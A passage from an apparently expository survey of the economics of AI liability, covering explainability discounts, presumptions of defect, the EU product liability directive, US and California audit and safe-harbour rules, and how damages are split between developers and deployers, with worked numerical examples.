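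There is an exception when customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals to make it safer. The rule then has to deny compensation to customers who don't take reasonable precautions. A strictly liable developer would want to announce even bad news, since customers who know about the danger would have fewer accidents.

The result for strict liability depends on every harmed customer recovering in full. If the probability of recovery were 0.4, customers would still bear 60% of the harm, so they would want to know about it and developers would again have a reason to hide it. Polinsky and Shavell also leave out the possibility that disclosed information could be used as evidence. That possibility gives a strictly liable developer the same reason not to disclose a danger as not to test for one.

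### When customers value the explanation itself

Some customers want an explanation for its own sake, such as a loan applicant asking why a lender turned her down. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two competing firms that sell AI-based products to such customers. The firms choose how to explain their systems' decisions, then the quality of their products, then their prices. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which method of explanation they prefer. A policy-maker sets a level of explanation, from none to full, and either requires both firms to provide it or lets each decide whether to offer it.

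Requiring some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanation can leave both firms and customers worse off. An optional standard sometimes does as well as a mandatory one, because firms that can offer different explanations avoid price wars and serve different kinds of customers. The best level for a policy-maker to set may be higher when the standard is optional. An unregulated market can also do as well as a regulated one, and its firms may choose the same level of explanation but use different methods.

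The paper's journal version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), models a policy-maker who cares only about customers. In this version, partial explanation can still be an equilibrium without regulation. In a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four authors work, co-author Tim Derdenger urges policy-makers not to impose a single rule on all markets.

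The model has no liability rule, accidents or court cases. Customers can see each product's quality, so an explanation can't reveal anything about how careful a firm was. Adopting an explanation method also costs the firms nothing. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that more explanation always benefits the people who buy AI products, but it doesn't bear on whether a developer should have to keep records that would help a stranger prove a claim. The papers in this section are all purely theoretical, and none of them tests its predictions on actual AI developers.

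## Liability rules that reward explainability

When an explanation mainly helps strangers prove their claims, customers have little reason to pay for it and the developer has a reason not to produce it. Legislators could change this by letting a developer pay less after an accident if people can explain its system, or by making it pay more if they can't.

### A discount for explainable systems

Gleb Papyshev and Keith Jin Deng Chan, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Sara Migliorini, of the University of Macau, proposed a discount of this kind in a talk, *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025). The International Public Policy Association lists the talk in its panel programme *AI Governance and Regulation*. Lingnan University in Hong Kong lists it too, along with a poster with the same abstract, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable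 Risks* (2025). The abstract mentions a game-theoretic model but gives no equations, and no full paper appears to be public. Lingnan labels the poster as peer-reviewed, but the organisers of the Tokyo conference that accepted it said in their call for papers, *Tokyo AI Safety 2025*, that their editors would choose submissions without peer review.

Papyshev, Keith Chan and Migliorini propose a liability regime for harm that no developer can fully prevent. They name two sources of such harm: specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted, and hallucination, in which a language model states invented facts. They argue that current regulation concentrates on preventing risks and doesn't settle who pays for the harm that remains. Under their regime, a developer's liability would fall as it demonstrated more explainability, measured against benchmarks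 that the industry would set and update. Courts would use the same benchmarks to decide whether a harm was unavoidable or came from a design flaw.

The idea can be tried on the running example without their equations. Under strict liability, a harmed person recovers damages with probability 0.4 if the system is opaque and 0.8 if the developer has spent $0.3 million on explainability. Suppose a developer with an explainable system pays only a share *s* of the damages. Its expected cost is then $(0.3 + 3.2*s*) million if it is careless and $(1.3 + 1.6*s*) million if it is careful. A careless developer with an opaque system still expects to pay $1.6 million.

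| Share of damages paid, *s* | Explainable, careless | Explainable, careful | Developer's choice | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | $3.50 million | $2.90 million | Opaque, careless | $4.0 million |
| 0.7 | $2.54 million | $2.42 million | Opaque, careless | $4.0 million |
| 0.5 | $1.90 million | $2.10 million | Opaque, careless | $4.0 million |
| 0.4 | $1.58 million | $1.94 million | Explainable, careless | $4.3 million |
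| 0.1 | $0.62 million | $1.46 million | Explainable, careless | $4.3 million |

An explainable developer is careful only if *s* is above 0.625, but the developer chooses explainability only if *s* is below about 0.41, so no discount makes the developer both explainable and careful. A discount large enough to make the developer choose explainability leaves society worse off than no discount, because the explanations cost $0.3 million and the developer takes no extra care.

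The same result holds with other numbers. A developer's incentive to take care depends on the fraction of the harm it expects to pay for, which is the recovery probability multiplied by *s*. To attract an opaque developer, the discount must bring that fraction below the 0.4 the developer already faces. If 0.4 was too low to make the developer careful, any lower fraction is too.

The argument assumes that explainability has no effect on the cost of care. Suppose that engineers who understand the system can make it just as safe for $0.5 million instead of $1 million. Being both careful and explainable then costs the developer $(0.8 + 1.6*s*) million, and the developer chooses to be both for any *s* between about 0.31 and 0.5. At *s* = 0.4, it pays $1.44 million, and society's cost falls to $2.8 million. A discount can work in this example only if explainability cuts the cost of care to less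 than $0.65 million.

The proposed discount may instead be narrower, covering only harm that care could not have prevented. In the example, half of a careless developer's expected harm would have happened even with care. If an explainable developer paid only the share *s* of damages for that half and full damages for the rest, being careful would cost it $0.6 million less than being careless, whatever the value of *s*. It would choose to be explainable and careful if *s* were below about 0.19, a discount of more than about 81%, and the cost to society would be $3.3 million instead of $4 million.

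This narrower rule resembles negligence with damages limited to the harm that due care would have prevented, and it is hard for a court to apply. When a careless developer's system causes an accident, there is an even chance that care would not have prevented it, and a court can't tell from a benchmark score which kind of accident it was. If *s* is zero and courts wrongly excuse more than three in eight of the avoidable accidents, the developer again does better by being careless.

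Any discount reduces victims' compensation. When explainability halves the cost of care and *s* is 0.4, they collect only 32% of their losses. An earlier paper in the Lingnan listing, *Developing a Liability Framework for Harms Arising from Specification Gaming* (2024), proposes a dedicated compensation fund, which could make up the difference. The fund would encourage safety only if riskier developers had to pay more into it.

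### A presumption against opaque systems

The law can also increase developers' expected liability for opaque systems by using a presumption, a conclusion a court must draw unless the other side disproves it. Under a presumption of defect, a court treats a product as defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Suppose the law presumes that an opaque system was defective and caused the harm, and the developer can never disprove this because it lacks records. The victim's probability of recovering damages from the developer of an opaque system then rises from 0.4 to 1.

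| Choice | Expected damages | Developer's cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, careless | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Opaque, careful | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Explainable, careless | $3.2 million | $3.5 million | $4.3 million |
| Explainable, careful | $1.6 million | $2.9 million | $3.3 million |

The presumption makes the developer careful even if it stays opaque, because care then costs it $3 million and carelessness costs it $4 million. The developer also chooses explainability, which lowers its cost to $2.9 million. Explainability costs an extra $0.3 million but saves the developer $0.4 million in damages, because a victim who has to prove her claim still fails one time in five. The extra spending prevents no accidents, so society would be better off if the developer were careful but opaque.

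Society gains from the explainability only if it also makes care cheaper. If it lowers the cost of the careful choice to $0.5 million, the social cost is $2.8 million. Society breaks even if the careful choice costs $0.7 million.

In that case a discount of 60% would also make the developer explainable and careful, but it would lead the developer to release more than the presumption would. A release costs the developer $1.44 million under the discount and $2.4 million under the presumption, which is much closer to the $2.8 million it costs society. A developer that expected to earn $2 million from releasing the system would release it under the discount and hold it back under the presumption.

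The presumption about defects has less effect if victims don't know whom to sue. If half the people harmed by an opaque system never learn whose it was, the recovery probability reaches only one half. At that probability, the developer's costs are $2 million whether or not it takes care. An explainable system would then cost the developer $0.9 million more than an opaque one, so it would keep its system opaque. The presumption therefore does little for the owner of the hacked bank account until someone traces the attack to a particular model.

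Presumptions also let people collect for harm that the system didn't cause. Suppose such claims cost an opaque developer another $0.5 million, however careful it is, and that an explainable developer can defeat them with its logs. The claims don't affect the choice between care and carelessness, but explainability now saves the developer $0.6 million instead of $0.1 million. Some developers that can't produce such logs would probably leave the market, as the suppliers of implant materials did. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu warns against extending presumptions of fault too far and prefers to combine transparency duties with court rules on disclosing evidence.

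Presumptions reward explainability much more under negligence. In the earlier example where explainability let courts judge care correctly, it saved a careful developer $0.3 million. If courts presumed that every opaque developer was negligent, the careful developer would pay $3 million if opaque and $1.3 million if explainable. Explainability would then save it $1.7 million, because proof of care defeats a negligence claim.

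A presumption can depend on how well the developer has investigated its system instead of on whether the system is explainable. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people can't be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Whether anyone foresees it depends mostly on how thoroughly the developer has studied its system. Rane proposes that the law presume against developers but let them rebut this by publishing analyses of their system's behaviour or having independent parties test it.

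In the earlier testing example, a strictly liable developer skipped the test because it expected to pay $0.4 million without it and $0.75 million with it. If the presumption let every victim of an untested system collect, skipping the test would cost the developer $1 million, so it would run the test, even though nothing would become easier to explain.

### Who sets the benchmark

To give a discount or lift a presumption, a court needs some measure of explainability. Papyshev, Keith Chan and Migliorini would leave this to benchmarks that the industry develops, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball similarly suggests that companies or a standards body agree on best practices for security and risk. Firms that followed them would have a safe harbour, with reduced liability or none. He thinks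 one advantage is that a start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices, rely on its insurance and still sell its product. He expects courts to erode any such protection over time. A reader replied that US carmakers comply with elaborate international standards for safety software and still get sued.

US judges have long been unwilling to let an industry decide how careful it has to be. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Learned Hand, whose test for negligence appears in the basic model, held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution.

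Developers who write their own industry's benchmark have two reasons to move slowly. They would like a test they already pass. And if the benchmark rises with every better method of explanation, they may prefer that nobody look for one, just as they may prefer that nobody look for new safety tools under a negligence rule.

Even a benchmark written by someone else can go wrong, because developers will work on whatever it measures. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this in 1991, in a principal-agent model where the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Let *t*₁ be the developer's effort to score well on the benchmark and *t*₂ its effort to make explanations that are true of the system. Their joint cost is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). Each unit of *t*₁ earns a reward α, in the form of lower liability, and *t*₂ earns nothing, though the developer does some of it because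 its own engineers find it useful. When α rises, *t*₂ changes at the rate

−*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

*C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more expensive as the developer does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much more expensive one task becomes when the developer does more of the other. The denominator is positive under the usual assumption that costs rise at an increasing rate. If the same few engineers do both tasks, *C*₁₂ is positive, so a larger reward for the score reduces honest explanation. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best reward for a measured task can be weak or zero. Their best-known example is teachers who would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if schools paid them by test scores.

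*C*₁₂ can also be negative. If the cheapest way to score well is to understand the system, work on the score lowers the cost of true explanations, and a larger reward increases both. A benchmark would probably have this property if it asked a developer to predict how its system's output would change when an examiner altered the input, with new inputs each time. Asking readers whether an explanation was clear would not have this effect.

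Explanations that pass the benchmark but don't help victims can greatly reduce a developer's liability. Suppose a developer can produce them for $50,000, which lifts the presumption and returns the recovery probability to 0.4. The developer would do this and be careless, at a cost of $1.65 million. The presumption would have achieved nothing, and society's cost would be $4.05 million.

Experts in a lawsuit might show that the explanations were empty, and the court would then apply the presumption after all. If this happened in more than one case in six, the developer would be careful again, because it would expect to pay for more than half the harm it caused. But genuine explainability would be cheaper for the developer than the imitation only if this happened in more than seven cases in eight.

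In the economics paper *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), Alex Chan argues that liability can create only those incentives that the record of a case supports. The best rule therefore depends on what the record contains, and may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, a rule that divides fault or a continuous warranty. Chan also considers "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers design the record as well as the medical recommendations. For example, a developer might have its system attach a warning to every recommendation, useful or not, so that the record always shows one.

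Outside examiners are one remedy, but how well they work depends largely on who pays them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the readings checked. Auditors in the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they inspected went on to pollute less. Explainability is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor of AI systems who wanted to please a client would have more room to do so.

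### What existing laws reward

Few legislators have tried to reward explainability itself. The laws and bills that come closest give developers reasons to hand over evidence, publish documents or hire an auditor.

| Rule | What changes the developer's liability | What it rewards or penalises | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2024/2853: disclosure | The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence that it had to disclose | Penalises withholding evidence | Applies to products released from 9 December 2026 |
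| EU Directive 2024/2853: complexity | The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is too difficult and the claim is likely | Penalises opacity | As above |
| EU Directive 2024/2853: state of the art | The developer owes nothing if nobody could have discovered the defect | Rewards neither explainability nor disclosure | As above, though countries may opt out |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | For high-risk systems, the court drops a presumption of causation if the claimant has reasonable access to the evidence | Rewards explainability, penalises withholding evidence | Withdrawn in 2025 |
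| US RISE Act | The developer is immune when professionals use its system, if it publishes certain documents | Rewards disclosure | Bill introduced in June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | An independent audit can help reduce liability | Rewards certification | Signed on 9 September 2026 |

Under the EU directive, a claimant first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which is the closest the directive comes to a duty to explain. If the developer doesn't disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

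A developer that never kept logs has nothing to disclose, so this first presumption gives it no reason to start keeping them, but the second does. The second presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant even after disclosure, and if she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works to benefit from the presumption. The developer can rebut either presumption, but it needs its own evidence to do so.

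This resembles the presumption in the calculation but is weaker. The claimant must still find the developer and show that her claim is likely, so the probability of recovery against an opaque developer will stay below 1. In the example, the developer is careful only if that probability exceeds one half, and there are no case records yet from which to estimate it. The directive covers personal injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the account holder recover her stolen money.

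Papyshev, Keith Chan and Migliorini complain, with some force, that existing rules neglect unavoidable harm. The state-of-the-art defence concerns only defects that nobody could have discovered. It is well known that language models invent facts, so a developer would struggle to argue that this defect was undiscoverable, even if it had no way to prevent it.

The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what the developer knew, so a single developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the industry as a whole would be liable less often if it knew less, because a published interpretability method that reveals a new kind of fault makes the defence harder for all developers to use. This applies even to systems released earlier if the manufacturer still controls them, for example through updates.

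The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have gone further towards rewarding explainability. As *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) points out, a claimant in the EU normally has to prove both a fault and its causal link to the harm. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, the defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

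That exception would have avoided much of the benchmark problem because it depended on whether the victim could prove her case. A polished explanation that told her nothing would not have qualified. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) predicted that firms using high-risk systems would respond by avoiding black-box models and publishing documentation explaining how their systems behave. The running example suggests a smaller response under strict liability, where the gain from escaping a full presumption was only $0.1 million. But the proposal concerned fault-based claims, where the gain was larger.

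The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would abandon the proposal and, according to the anonymous website AI Standard of Care, confirmed the withdrawal that October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in each country and that new liability laws should wait until the EU's AI Act was fully in force. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, warned of a "Wild West". People whose losses fall outside the product liability directive, including the account holder, must now rely on ordinary national law.

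In the United States, policy-makers have shown more interest in safe harbours. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel that listed them among six tools for governing AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its system makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the specification that guides the system's behaviour and a model card describing the system's training, intended uses and test results. It would also have to keep these documents up to date and tell professionals about the system's known limitations and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

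None of this requires anyone to be able to determine why the system produced a given output. In the running example, the bill sets *s* to zero in exchange for documents. The developer's cheapest choice is to publish them and be careless, provided a court wouldn't call that reckless. The bill relies on professionals to catch the errors and to refuse to buy a system whose documents reveal too many.

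California's approach relies on auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), developers don't have to obtain an audit, but under one of the laws an audit can help reduce liability for AI harm. SB 813 also creates a voluntary higher tier of government-credentialed auditors called independent verification organisations.

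An audit under these laws examines whether a developer has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. The state's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requirement makes an output explainable. The idea behind verification organisations was broader. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes the version promoted by the non-profit group Fathom, in which verifiers assess interpretability among other outcomes and a verified developer gains a rebuttable presumption that it met the standard of care.

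Such a presumption makes developers careful only if careless ones fail the audit often enough. Suppose courts find careless developers negligent 40% of the time unless they are verified, and never find a verified developer negligent. Apart from the audit fee, a careful developer that always passes pays only $1 million for testing. A careless developer that passes with probability *g* expects to pay $1.6(1 − *g*) million in damages. Care is therefore cheaper only if *g* is less than 3/8.

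The new laws try to keep *g* low. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry can't simply "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests expected to impair their objectivity, and nobody may lead an audit of matters they were responsible for at the company in the past 12 months. Mondaq mentions no rule assigning auditors to companies at random or paying them from a common fund, so developers will probably choose and pay their own, as the plants in Gujarat usually did.

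Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If claimants can obtain them in a lawsuit, a careless developer has a reason not to ask for an audit. Choosing to be audited would then be a better signal of care, but the developers with the most to hide would go unexamined while audits are voluntary. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

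## Sharing liability between developer, deployer and user

AI systems often harm people through a deployer, the firm or professional that uses a developer's system. For example, a hospital buys a diagnostic model, and a doctor decides whether to follow its advice. The developer could have trained the model better and the doctor could have checked the advice, but neither can fully see how much effort the other made. When a patient is harmed, the law has to divide the damages between them. The US RISE Act would leave the damages almost entirely with the professional, while strict liability on the developer would shift them to the developer.

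### Splitting one sum between two parties

In the running example, a careless developer leaves a 4% risk of $100 million in harm, and a careful one spends $1 million to halve that risk. Suppose a deployer can also spend $0.4 million to check the system's outputs, which catches 40% of the failures.

| Developer | Deployer | Spending | Expected harm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Doesn't check | $0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
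| Careful | Doesn't check | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Careless | Checks | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Careful | Checks | $1.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |

Society does best if both take care, but no fixed division of the damages achieves this, because the developer would have to bear more than five-sixths and the deployer more than half. If the deployer checks, the developer's care prevents only $1.2 million of harm, so the developer won't spend $1 million on care for a smaller share. The deployer won't check a careful developer's system unless it bears more than half. Only the developer takes care if the deployer's share is under a quarter, and only the deployer does if it is over half. In between, either outcome is an equilibrium, and each party prefers the one in which the other takes care. Holmström showed in 1982 that this is a general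 problem for teams whose members divide a fixed total and can't see each other's effort.

One solution is to charge each of them for the whole harm and give the second payment to the state. Both would then take care, but together they would expect to pay $2.4 million for $1.2 million of harm, so they would hold back some systems worth releasing.

The developer also has more reason to take care if the deployer can see how careful it was. A deployer that bears all the damages would pay $1.2 million more for a system it knew had been developed carefully, and care costs the developer only $1 million. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proved a similar result for ordinary products in 2005. They showed that making users pay for all harm to strangers is efficient if users can afford the damages and can observe the manufacturer's investment in safety. Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI reach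 different answers largely because they make different assumptions about what the deployer can see.

### Who should pay for hallucinations

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026), a revision of their 2025 working paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh assume that the deployer can't see the developer's investment. The deployer is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who chooses between a safe activity and a risky one. The safe activity is worth nothing to the expert and harms nobody. The risky one is worth *V*, but with probability *q* circumstances are bad and it causes harm *H* to a third party. The expert then also suffers a loss *d*, mainly to his reputation, whoever pays the damages.

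The developer moves first. It starts from a publicly known level of accuracy, privately decides how much to improve it, and sets a price. The expert sees the price but not the improvement. If he buys the system, he receives a recommendation, decides whether to pay for a check, and then chooses an activity. The system's accuracy, ρ, is the probability that its recommendation is based on sound information and is right. Otherwise the system has hallucinated, and its recommendation is no better than a random guess. A check exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm.

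When the expert is liable, which De Chiara and colleagues call operator liability, he bears every consequence of his decision, so he chooses correctly between checking and taking the risk. But the developer invests nothing, because it pays no damages and customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. A high price can't reveal the improvement, because a more accurate system costs no more to supply to each customer.

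An unchecked system causes harm with probability *q*(1 − ρ)/2, so a liable developer improves accuracy until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches *qH*/2. If the developer expects the expert to check, it stops when that cost reaches (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, because the check will catch many of the errors. The expert has less reason to check when someone else is liable.

De Chiara and colleagues prove that operator liability can be better only if it leads the expert to check. Otherwise the developer's investment is lost with no benefit in return. They also prove that developer liability is always better once the baseline technology is accurate enough. The next table shows why by applying their formulas to the values behind one of their charts: *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and a cost of 0.2 for a check. The last two columns describe a third rule, under which the developer pays only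 if the expert checked and found nothing wrong.

| Baseline accuracy | Expert pays: chance of harm | Expert pays: joint profit | Developer pays: chance of harm | Developer pays: joint profit | Developer pays after a check: chance of harm | Developer pays after a check: joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 | 5.5% | 0.99 | 1.4% | 1.19 |
| 70% | 0.9% | 1.74 | 2.9% | 1.78 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
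| 90% | 1.5% | 2.36 | 0.3% | 2.60 | 0.3% | 2.40 |

Joint profit also measures social welfare here, because damages cover the whole harm. A liable expert checks the system if its accuracy is between 14% and 89%. Below that range he doesn't use it, and above it he follows it without checking. Harm therefore becomes more likely under operator liability when the baseline rises from 70% to 90%. An expert who isn't liable never checks at these values, because protecting his reputation isn't enough reason to. The better of the first two rules changes at a baseline of about 65%.

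At 70%, developer liability does slightly better even though harm is three times as likely. Checks cost money and lead the expert to reject hallucinated advice that happens to be right, so he passes up some risks worth taking. This ranking assumes victims recover their full losses. A patient who expected to recover less than her loss would probably prefer a doctor who checked.

The third rule does best in the first two rows. But it leads the expert to check any system with an accuracy below 93%, and at a baseline of 90% these checks cost more than they are worth. It is also demanding to apply, because a court must establish both that the expert checked and that he found nothing wrong. If the court can establish only that he checked, an expert with little reputation at stake would check to escape liability, then go ahead even if he found a hallucination. De Chiara and colleagues warn that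 the litigation costs could be unreasonably high.

They also find that a better method of checking may leave the system less accurate, because a developer that expects a thorough check invests little. At the values in the table, a developer that expects a check improves accuracy by only a fifth as much as one that doesn't. A better baseline can also reduce joint profit, if it makes the system just reliable enough for the expert to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

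If the expert has a stronger reputation to protect, with *d* at 16 instead of 4, he checks even when the developer pays. But he checks systems that are 6% to 61% accurate, when he should check those that are 23% to 95% accurate. He therefore uses some systems too poor to be worth using, and trusts others that he ought to check.

These results apply to activities too dangerous to undertake without advice. If the risky activity is worth undertaking even without advice, the expert behaves the same way whoever is liable, so De Chiara and colleagues recommend developer liability, which at least improves the system.

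A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise commits the developer to investing, since it will pay for its own mistakes. Customers who understand this will pay more for the system. Developers have less reason to make this promise for harms that customers wouldn't be sued over.

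### When the deployer trusts the system too much

De Chiara and colleagues assume that the expert estimates the system's accuracy correctly, but people who work with automated advice often trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study how this bias affects the division of damages.

In their model, the law first sets the user's share α of the damages, and the manufacturer bears the rest. A single manufacturer chooses the system's accuracy and price. The user, who may be a doctor or a bank, buys a prediction about whether circumstances are good or bad. If it is favourable, she can make an effort that nobody else observes to find out whether acting on it would bring any benefit. She acts unless she learns that it wouldn't. If the prediction was wrong, acting causes a harm *c*. She increases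 her effort until the cost of a little more equals

α(1 − *q̃*)(1 − *v*)*c*

Here *q̃* is the accuracy the user believes the system has, and *v* is the chance that acting would bring a benefit in good circumstances. If she judges accuracy correctly and bears all the damages, both her effort and the system's accuracy are efficient. De Chiara and colleagues find instead that a developer invests nothing when the user is liable. The results differ because Obidzinski and Oytana's user pays more for a system that really is more accurate, so the manufacturer earns a return on its investment without being liable.

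Automation bias reduces the user's effort to find errors. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and she believes it is right 95% of the time. She expects half as many errors as there are, so she has half the incentive to look for them. The same happens if the system is 99% accurate and she believes it is 99.5% accurate. The proportional loss of incentive depends on the size of her mistake relative to the true error rate, so a slight overestimate of a very reliable system can reduce her incentive by the same proportion as a large overestimate of a poor one.

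A user's misjudgment of a system's accuracy also affects how much the manufacturer invests, because the manufacturer charges her for the accuracy she perceives. The manufacturer spends too much on accuracy if perceived accuracy rises faster than real accuracy, and too little if it rises more slowly. Underspending is more likely for very accurate systems, because perceived accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the user already overrates the system, her estimate has less room to rise than its real accuracy.

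If a user always underestimates the number of errors by half and is fully liable, the manufacturer earns half the social value of an improvement in accuracy. Sharing the damages equally raises this to about three-quarters, but it cuts the user's incentive to make an effort from half of what it should be to a quarter. Whether sharing helps depends on whether the manufacturer or the user does more to prevent harm, and Obidzinski and Oytana can give only a condition, not a general answer.

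They also describe a case in which sharing could raise the user's effort. If perceived accuracy rises faster than real accuracy, a liable manufacturer builds a less accurate system. The user notices and may work harder. This is a weak argument for making manufacturers liable, because the gain comes from selling people a worse product. In the example of the user who sees half the errors, doubling the damages she pays and exempting the manufacturer would correct both parties' incentives. But a court would need to know how biased she was, which is hard to measure and varies from one use to another.

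The evidence on automation bias is mixed too. Obidzinski and Oytana cite one study in which managers relied too much on advice from AI, another in which radiologists relied on it too little, and a third in which child-protection workers showed no significant bias in either direction. Their model can also cover users who trust a system too little. Such users make too much effort when they are fully liable.

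Explanations have had little success in reducing automation bias, according to Obidzinski and Oytana, who cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In that study, people relied less excessively on the AI when they were made to think about the problem themselves, for instance by deciding before they saw its answer. An explanation may reassure users more than it informs them, so liability rules that assume users have understood it may expect too much.

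### An oracle or a colleague

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations improve doctors' behaviour. They compare two extreme kinds of diagnostic system, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains its diagnosis as fully as another doctor would.

With the Oracle, the doctor decides whether to agree before anyone knows whether it is right. She pays nothing if her diagnosis is correct. If she rejects a correct diagnosis, she bears the full liability *L*. If she accepts a wrong one, she may be able to blame the manufacturer for part of it, so her payoff is *X*, a loss written as a negative number between −*L* and 0. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right. Agreeing is worth (1 − *p*)*X* on average and disagreeing is worth −*pL*. The two are equal at

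*p*′ = *X*/(*X* − *L*)

If the doctor's share is half of the full liability, *X* is −*L*/2 and she does better by agreeing once accuracy passes the threshold *p*′, which is one third. The threshold is 20% if she would bear a quarter of the liability and 50% if she would bear all of it. These payoffs are hypothetical, and Wei and colleagues don't estimate them from any cases.

A regulator wouldn't approve a system that is right only a third of the time, so the result matters most if *p* is the doctor's own estimate for a particular patient. Suppose she examines a patient and thinks there is a 40% chance that the system is right. Full liability is $1 million, and she bears half of it if she wrongly agrees with the system and all of it if she wrongly disagrees. Agreeing then costs her an expected $300,000 and disagreeing costs $400,000, so she goes along with a diagnosis that she thinks is probably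 wrong. Wei and colleagues compare this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid difficult patients to protect themselves from lawsuits.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears *L* for every mistake, because the explanation gave her the means to notice it. She can either agree every time or assess each diagnosis herself. Wei and colleagues describe her by a diligence *k* between 0 and 1 and the system by an explainability *E* between 0 and 1. When she assesses the diagnoses, she detects a share *kpE* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*) of the right ones. Assessing them costs her less than always agreeing if her diligence is above

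*k*′ = (1 − *pE*)/((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

| Explainability *E* | Diligence needed if the system is right 70% of the time | Diligence needed if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A clearer explanation lets less diligent doctors assess the system for themselves, which supports the argument of Wei and colleagues. They treat accuracy as fixed, since regulators approve only systems that are accurate enough. But the last column shows that, unless the explanation is perfect, a more accurate system makes assessment worthwhile for fewer doctors. De Chiara and colleagues also find that experts stop checking as systems improve. The formulas leave out the time an assessment takes, which would discourage doctors further.

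Wei and colleagues expect opacity to move blame towards the manufacturer, but give reasons why it may not. A patient has to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when nobody can explain it, and suing the doctor is easier. Only 547 product liability cases went to court in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. It is also debatable whether a diagnostic system that misses a tumour is defective under European law, which defines defects by safety rather than performance. If patients mostly sue doctors, *X* is close to −*L*, and the doctor has much less reason to agree with advice she doubts.

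How the hospital uses the system may matter as much as the system's explanations. Wei and colleagues cite research in radiology showing that doctors judge most independently when the AI gives its opinion after they have formed their own. They depart from its advice less often when it reads the images first or filters out those it classifies as normal.

### Safety rules along the supply chain

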